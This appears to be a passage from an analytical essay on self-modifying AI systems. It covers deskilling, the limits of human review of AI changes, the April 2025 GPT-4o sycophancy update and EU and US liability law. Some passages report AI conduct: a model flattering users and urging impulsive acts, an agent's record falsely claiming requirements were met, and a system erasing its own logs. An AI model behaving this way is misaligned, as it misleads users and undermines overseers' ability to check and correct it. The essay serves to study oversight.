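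Frequent updates make the problem worse. If each nightly update has a compatibility of 0.99, and each night's errors affect new cases and are never corrected, then after 30 nights the assistant gets only 74% of the cases it originally got right (0.99³⁰), even though its overall accuracy could be rising. Workers in the experiment with Marvin had 75 rounds to adjust to one change, whereas a nurse who sees five patients of a certain kind each day might see only those five before the next update.

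### Whether users notice

Users could adapt if they noticed that a system had changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with 252 people who used face recognition to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Each person did eight searches, each with one of two models chosen at random. The newer model was much better at finding and ranking matches, and returned an average of 20 results, compared with 378 for the older one.

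Even so, when asked whether the model had changed since their last search, people were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They often mistook a change for normal variation, or thought the model had changed when it hadn't. The better model also helped them less than might be expected from its scores. They found 63% of the available matches with it, up from 56%, but were no better at avoiding false ones. Eight searches are very few, and professionals who use one tool every day might notice more. But a nightly rewrite of a few instructions would be much harder to notice than a drop from hundreds of results to 20.

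Users' trust can be slow to adjust when a system gets worse or better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. In the experiments for *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions, particularly for the type of question the system had got wrong. Nurses might therefore follow the rule about patients under forty for weeks after it took effect. Once it had visibly failed, they might distrust the assistant's advice on chest discomfort long after the hospital had restored the old instructions.

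### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

Working regularly without AI may not be enough to keep a professional's skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the months after it arrived. If their drop in detection was real deskilling, this did not prevent it. One possible reason is a lack of feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually does not find out. At the hospital, nurses could record their own judgement for one patient in ten before seeing the assistant's suggestion, which would give the department about 20 unaided decisions a day.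 The hospital would then have to tell the nurses what happened to those patients so they could learn whether they were right.

Professionals' skills have to be tested periodically without the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI systematically overstated how well they did later without it. Routine work is also a poor test of one person's skill. An endoscopist whose true detection rate is 28% could easily score anywhere from 19% to 37% over 100 examinations. A hospital would need about 820 examinations from before the change and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall.

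Prepared cases with known answers are more efficient. The hospital could mix some of the roughly ninety young heart patients in its records with ordinary cases and ask physicians and nurses to assess them unaided. It could also put a dangerous draft rule among harmless ones and see whether the physician rejects it. Bainbridge cautions that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has imagined, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known failures.

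Telling users about changes takes little effort, and *Assessing Policy Updates* cites evidence that a simple notice can help repair trust after a failure. But a bare announcement does not tell people what to do differently. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo identification site that a new model was available and let them switch between it and the old one for two weeks. The users developed conflicting theories about how each model worked. Some thought the new one was better at matching facial features, while another trusted the old one more for this.

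A useful notice would describe the types of case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. To write one, the hospital has to run both versions on the same cases and look at the eight, which also gives it the compatibility score. It could then refuse any update that scores too low, or release changes together every few months so that staff have time to learn how the assistant behaves. Fewer updates would delay some improvements, but the nurse example suggests that staff might gain little from those improvements until they had learned to use them.

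Interface design could help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it to AI assistants. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are more sceptical of standard remedies. They extend Bainbridge's idea of irony, in which a solution makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. For instance, if a hospital issues a notice every morning, its nurses may learn to dismiss notices.

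### Skills that people can reasonably give up

Not every lost skill is worth saving. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and nobody thinks bridges are less safe as a result. In expert comments on the Polish study (Science Media Centre, 2025), one argument is that lost skill hardly matters if doctors with AI find more cancers. Another is that a biased system could make mistakes on a huge scale if nobody supervises it.

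For a tool that does not change, whether the benefit outweighs the loss of skill is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose AI raises detection by *g* percentage points when it is available, and reliance on it lowers detection by *l* points when it is not. Patients benefit overall if the AI is available for more than *l*/(*l* + *g*) of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI added 8.1 points. With a loss of six points, the AI would have to be available for about 43% of examinations, which most hospitals could manage easily. But if the Polish figures reflect only the effect of AI, doctors did worse even with it on than they had before it was introduced, and making it more available would not make up for the loss.

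The calculation treats skill as a backup for when the tool is unavailable. With a self-modifying system, people also need skill while the tool is running, to recognise when a new version is worse than the last. Lost skill would distort the ratings that guide the triage assistant's next change, so the assistant and the nurses could both get worse while agreeing more often.

Some skills are still safe to give up, such as phrasing routine questions, but not recognising a heart attack in a young patient. The hospital needs several people who can review the assistant's instructions, though not every nurse has to be able to. Those people need to assess such patients regularly without the assistant, learn the patients' outcomes, and have enough time to train their successors.

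## Whether human reviewers catch bad changes

Even a physician whose clinical skills have not declined can approve a dangerous draft, for instance by reading it in a hurry or trusting the test scores beside it. How much an approval step protects against bad changes depends on how often this happens.

A reviewer has to stop bad changes and let good ones through, and has to do both before the delay costs more than the review is worth. Someone who rejects every draft catches all the bad ones, so a detection rate means little without the share of good changes that pass. Suppose a share *b* of drafts is bad, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those and passes a share *p* of the good ones. The share of bad drafts among the approved ones is then

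b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)p]

If 5% of drafts are bad, and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones and passes 90% of the good ones, 2.8% of the approved drafts will be bad. The closest evidence on *d* and *p* comes from experiments in which people judged AI recommendations, AI-written code or actions that an agent proposed.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists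 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real product.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI. The review adds that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. This matters for reviewing self-modifying systems because a system that drafts a change can easily draft a persuasive reason for it too.

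### Code that looks fine

Reviewing a change is harder than rating one image because the reviewer has to imagine cases where the change would go wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 programmers who used a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the written requirements. The triage assistant's draft about patients under forty is similar, since it scores well on the nurses' ratings.

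The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 attempts they did some checking beyond the required minimum, but much of it could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In five attempts, programmers produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise what it meant.

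Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, depending on the defect, so the 39% average depends on which defects were tested. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether a programmer had fixed the defect. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

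People do even worse when nobody has told them what to look for. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two of 14 developers caught security problems that their task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

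### What the approver sees

Some of these failures come from poor information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless in isolation. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

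Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
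| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain, because after adjustment the last display could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 points better than the log to four points worse. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two displays.

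Better displays also made people reject more safe requests. If 50 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, then at the rates in the table, people using the last display would approve about 15 fewer unsafe requests than people using the first, but reject about 55 more safe ones. That trade is worth making in triage, but perhaps not for an agent that books meeting rooms. The rates are probably optimistic for both settings, because people who see an unsafe request every other time are likely to look harder than people who see one a month.

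A better display can also make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. A new interface listed each requirement of the task and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With it, people who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Participants' average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The interface may have contributed to this by showing a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own record wrongly claimed to have met it.

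Reviewers can also err by distrusting a change because an AI made it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between pairs of AI-written security fixes, then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the label. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, but their reasons for stopping a review were much the same for AI-written and human-written changes. Some reviewers are therefore biased against AI, but the bias seems too weak to offset the tendency to approve changes that look plausible.

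### Review under load

People in these experiments had one request at a time and knew they were being studied. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a real software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

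The company's total volume more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

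The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still have no comments, so the figures do not prove that they stopped checking the changes, although an organisation would see the same pattern if they had.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code for AI research, human comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted changes fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate by June 2026. Comments on changes made without AI also fell, to 46%, so AI authorship cannot fully explain the decline. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

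Some people switch approval off when they get too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

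Yet there was no visible harm to the software company. The share of its pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged.

This measure can miss harm in several ways, some of which He and colleagues acknowledge. A team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. At the hospital, for example, nobody would reverse the rule about patients under forty until a diagnosis came back from elsewhere. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. Engineers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold on one estimate, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired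 old faults or new ones.

Still, the result counts against the view that software falls apart without close human reading. The share of changes that drew a written human comment almost halved. If those comments had been preventing many serious and obvious faults, reversals should have risen. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the faults instead, or human comments had seldom been about such faults. Either explanation weakens the case for having a person read every change when mistakes show quickly and can be undone. The result is little help in judging changes whose harm is rare and delayed.

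AI assistance for human reviewers also has limits. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Test results and human impressions conflicted for a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's second account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

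The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The company had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in an account that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part on its forum. The triage assistant has the same weakness because it uses quick ratings from nurses.

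Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests generally looked good, and users in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

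By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to a copy of the first account on Longterm Wiki, so the model could affect many people in a few days.

In the first account, OpenAI promised changes to training and more ways for users to test models before release. In the second, it promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the trial results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates.

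OpenAI's staff trained and released the model, so this was not self-modification. But the episode raises a problem for automated acceptance, because the update passed both the stored tests and a trial on live users. In defence of automated acceptance, the new sycophancy tests will probably catch this particular fault if it recurs.

The episode only partly supports requiring human approval for each change. Testers sensed a problem that the tests missed, but people also approved the release. The episode does support letting reviewers stop a change over a concern they cannot yet quantify. The usefulness of that power depends on how often testers feel the same unease about updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI does not report. The episode also gives some support to advance approval. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so a plan that required a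 test for each rule would have included one for sycophancy. A plan that required assessing the changes in combination, as the FDA asks of device makers, would also have directed reviewers to the right issue.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law relies heavily on human oversight. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

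The article also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI, and requires providers to enable awareness of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness may not be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues told the programmers in their study at the start that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. One participant later explained that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

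*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but do not address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can follow, and people who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention. The paper adds that using such systems erodes the skills needed for oversight. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

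The criticism is fair, but it is partly about how organisations might comply with Article 14. The article requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a provider whose overseers miss most faults would struggle to show this. A larger gap for self-modifying systems is that the article covers a system's operation and output, but does not expressly require anyone to approve a change the system makes to itself.

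For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. A second reviewer helps less than if each reviewer's chance of catching a defect were independent, because a fault that is hard for one person to find tends to be hard for the next. If two programmers each had an independent 39% chance of catching a defect, at least one of them would catch it 63% of the time. On the task where only 8% succeeded, the same calculation gives 15%.

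### Making review work better

Defenders of human review can reply that organisations have mostly tried it in its worst form, with many hurried decisions and little information. Hossain and colleagues' results support the point about information. Their work also suggests that software could take over the checks that can be written as rules, leaving people to judge the rest. The monitor behind their display detected 89% of violations in a separate test, and when it could block actions, the share of attacks that succeeded with one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

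Another remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves an agent's plan once instead of every step. This reduces fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who assumed the agent would follow its plan, which it may not do. At the hospital, a weekly batch of seven drafts would let the physician see how they interact. It would improve the review only if the physician spent more than the usual half-hour on it, or if the program first discarded the weaker drafts. Similarly, research cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that different ways of overseeing computer-using agents changed how often people encountered a bad action more than how well they corrected it.

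Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The physician could therefore read a draft and write down which patients it would affect before opening the test scores and the program's reasons.

A hospital cannot judge from any of this whether its own reviewer is any good. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing reviewers with seeded errors, which are harmless but materially incorrect proposals that testers plant among the real ones and block before they can take effect. The organisation also tracks how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If approval is a formality, the system is more autonomous in practice than the organisation claims in its policy.

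A rejection rate is a weak measure by itself. If 5% of drafts are bad and the physician catches every one, there is still about a 5% chance of no rejections in 60 nights. Planted drafts measure detection more clearly, but results accumulate slowly. With one every two weeks, the hospital would have 26 results after a year. If the physician caught 20 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 89%. Several hospitals with similar assistants could pool their results. The planted drafts would have to vary in difficulty, because detection differed so much between defects in the programming study.

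Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained just six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If alertness fades that fast, a planted draft every two weeks would measure the physician's alertness but do little to maintain it.

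The hospital should decide beforehand what detection rate it needs. A physician who catches nine in ten planted drafts protects the assistant's clinical instructions well. If the rate is closer to the programmers' 39%, the hospital should limit what the nightly program may change, because otherwise the physician's signature will mostly just give people someone to blame.

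## Who is accountable for a change nobody reviewed

If a physician approves a dangerous draft rule, the hospital knows who approved it. When the nightly program adopts the rule without review, everyone involved has an excuse. The company that supplies the language model never saw the rule about chest discomfort. The assistant's maker wrote the program that drafts rules, but did not write this rule. The hospital's managers bought a product that was supposed to improve itself, and the nurse followed a tool that had worked well the day before.

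### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet this condition, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. But a machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it will do, and blaming either seems unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

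The argument applies better to self-modifying systems than to most AI. The maker of a model with fixed weights can test the version that customers will use, even though the model may be hard to understand. The triage assistant changes its own instructions after release, so its maker cannot test every version in advance.

One reply is that Matthias asks for too much foresight. A dog's owner does not know whom the dog will bite, but still answers for letting a dangerous dog run loose. Nobody at the hospital could have predicted the rule about patients under forty, but anyone who thought about it could have predicted that a program rewarded by hurried ratings would sometimes produce a bad rule. The experiments that Shao and colleagues published in 2025 make this harder to deny.

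Someone also decided to do without review, which is why nobody knew what the draft contained. It was in plain English, and a physician could have checked it in half an hour. Philosophers similarly argue that drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when it crashes but are to blame for having chosen to drive. At the hospital, people chose to switch on automatic adoption, let it change clinical instructions, and use quick ratings as the only feedback.

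This works well for instructions but less well for weights. Engineers cannot tell what an update to Composer's weights will do by reading it, so Cursor chooses to release updates that tests can only partly check. Taking such a risk is not always wrong. If a system's changes help far more people than they hurt, and its owner tested them as well as anyone could, a particular injury may be an accident for which nobody deserves blame, even if someone should compensate the injured person.

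When many people share the blame, each may also bear little of it. A purchasing committee, an IT manager and the maker's product team may each have made a small, defensible choice. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such gaps in responsibility are not inevitable, because they depend on how people assign duties as they develop and adopt the technology. If she is right, the hospital can close much of the gap by naming, before it switches the program on, the person who will answer for any changes the program adopts.

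Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), point out that "responsibility" can mean deserving blame, owing an explanation to the people affected, answering to the public, or having a duty to prevent harm. A court could order someone to compensate the 36-year-old woman whom the assistant told to wait, even if nobody could tell her why the rule changed.

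### Blame and the nearest person

People who had little control over a failure may still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. On that flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Much of the later discussion focused on their errors.

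The nurse who agreed that the woman could wait is in a similar position. The log links the decision to the nurse by name, but the rule only to a program's account. An investigator who starts with the patient reaches the nurse first and may stop there. But nobody had told the nurse that the instructions had changed overnight, and even experienced professionals often accept a wrong suggestion from a tool they trust.

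Some operators do deserve blame. A nurse who skipped a basic examination made a mistake with or without the assistant. Elish's cases are a reason to ask what the nearest person could have known and done in the time available. The same question applies to a physician who approves changes, because a physician with ten minutes to read thirty drafts is as easy to blame as the nurse.

### What the EU's new product liability rules change

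European law now addresses the problem Matthias raised, as far as compensation is concerned. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but they must prove the damage, the defect and the link between the two.

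Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to a recital in the law's introductory text, manufacturers who build a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a learning system therefore cannot escape liability simply by showing that it did not foresee what the system learned. The drafters regarded liability without fault as the only adequate way to share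 the risks of modern technology fairly.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release. Makers of self-modifying systems could have used that defence in almost every case. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and a recital mentions machine-learning algorithms. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. It also controls changes made by others if it authorises or consents to them.

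When continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the result as a new product from the moment of the change. This restarts the period for claims, which is ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. It may also bring older systems under the new rules. If a hospital installed an assistant in 2025 and the assistant substantially modified itself in 2027, it would arguably count as a product put into service in 2027, though courts would have to settle this.

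The law still allows one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that, while it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew. The defence would probably fail for the rule about patients under forty, because physicians know that young people can have heart attacks and a test on past cases would have exposed the danger. It might be stronger for a change to the weights that passed every test available at the time. Member states may limit or exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

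### Getting the evidence

A patient cannot see inside the assistant, so the directive requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. Defendants may have to compile new documents from their records, but disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. If a defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, for example by lacking a log that the law requires.

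If proof remains excessively difficult because the case is technically complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can contest all of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a claimant cannot use it to obtain old instructions that the maker's program has overwritten. She might argue that the maker should have kept a log, but the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, she would have to rely on another law that required a log or persuade the court that proof is excessively difficult.

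The directive also covers only some kinds of harm: death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss alone. If a self-modifying system gradually became biased against certain loan applicants, those applicants would have to rely on other laws.

### Four parties and one injury

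Suppose the maker sold the triage assistant after 9 December 2026, in a country that has adopted the directive, with the nightly program built in. The maker rents the language model from a supplier, and the hospital switched the program on.

| Party | Its part in the woman's injury | Position under the directive | Other exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Its model followed the rule it received | Liable only if the model itself was defective; could blame the maker's design or instructions | Its contract with the maker |
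| Device maker | Designed a program that adopts clinical rules without review | Liable without fault if the assistant was defective and caused the injury | Regulators, if the assistant is a medical device |
| Hospital | Switched the program on and gave staff no notice | Not usually liable as a mere user | National negligence law |
| Nurse | Agreed that the woman could wait | Not liable | Negligence law, often through the hospital as employer, and professional discipline |

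Under the directive, neither a third party's act, such as the nurse's mistake, nor a contract term reduces what the maker owes the woman. The maker may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The directive protects against moral crumple zones where compensation is concerned, but it does not stop the hospital from disciplining the nurse.

If the supplier had replaced the model without telling anyone and the new one misread a safe instruction, the woman could claim the full amount from either company. The maker is liable for defective components within its control, so it has a good reason to insist on fixed model versions.

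If the hospital's own staff wrote the nightly program, the hospital could itself count as a manufacturer. The term covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. It also covers an organisation that develops a product for its own use, even if it is publicly funded. The original manufacturer does not consent to a hospital's add-on merely by making it technically possible. But if the manufacturer can still send updates, the product remains in some sense within its control, and courts will have to decide when a customer's change falls outside that control.

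Causation may be the hardest part of the woman's claim. She needs to show that the rule led to the delay and that the delay made her condition worse. Comparing how the old and new instructions handle her case could help with the first point, if someone kept both. The second is an ordinary medical question that can't be answered from logs.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

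Germany caught up when its parliament passed the reform in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will probably be a few weeks late, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

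These delays matter to patients because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. A patient in a country that is late in adopting the directive may have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim against the state for the delay.

### When a hospital becomes the provider

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, which has to test, document and monitor a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already in use or on sale, makes a substantial change to such a system that leaves it high-risk, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but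 generally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

A hospital could most easily become a provider accidentally by changing a system's purpose, for example if staff set up a general-purpose chatbot to triage patients. A hospital that develops its own assistant and puts it into service under its own name is the provider from the start.

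Article 25 is harder to apply to a change that a system makes to itself. If the provider planned for the change in its initial assessment, the modification is not substantial and the provider stays responsible. If nobody planned for it, someone has to decide who made it. The maker wrote the nightly program, the hospital switched it on, and the nurses' ratings shaped the result. A court could conclude that the hospital made the change and so became the provider, even though nobody there made a decision when the program ran at two in the morning.

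It seems more sensible to ask who chose to allow unplanned changes. The maker did if it sold a program with no limits on what it could rewrite, and the hospital did if it removed limits the maker had set. The parties can clarify much of this in their contract before the duties begin. Article 25 transfers regulatory duties and does not itself determine who pays an injured patient, though a provider's breach of those duties may help the patient prove a defect.

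### Directors who never asked

In its March 2026 post on self-improving AI, Stanford Law School argues that company boards already risk liability under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The argument rests on a series of court decisions.

*Caremark* (1996) established that directors can be liable for failing to build a system that brings serious risks to their attention. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors fail in this duty if they make no real attempt to create a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In either case, shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court let the claim proceed because the board had no system for monitoring food safety, a risk central to the business. *McDonald's*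 (2023) extended the duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility.

Stanford Law School applies this to companies whose main products depend on self-improving AI. A board may have failed in the first way if it never arranged to be told whether such a system could be controlled, and in the second if it was told that the system was erasing its own logs and did nothing. After *McDonald's*, the technology chief who designed the system could be liable too.

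The main case on the other side is *SolarWinds*. Hackers had used the company's software updates to enter the networks of thousands of customers, and shareholders sued the directors for poor oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in 2022 because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed. Delaware courts have been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to ordinary business risks and have not automatically extended *Marchand* to software. Stanford Law School acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as a central risk of this kind, and nobody has brought such a case.

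According to the post, a medium-sized logistics firm with a self-rewriting routing agent might make a cleaner test case than a leading AI laboratory. A medical device maker seems better still because, like the ice cream company, it makes a product that can injure people and answers to a safety regulator. A late delivery is closer to the business risk in *SolarWinds*.

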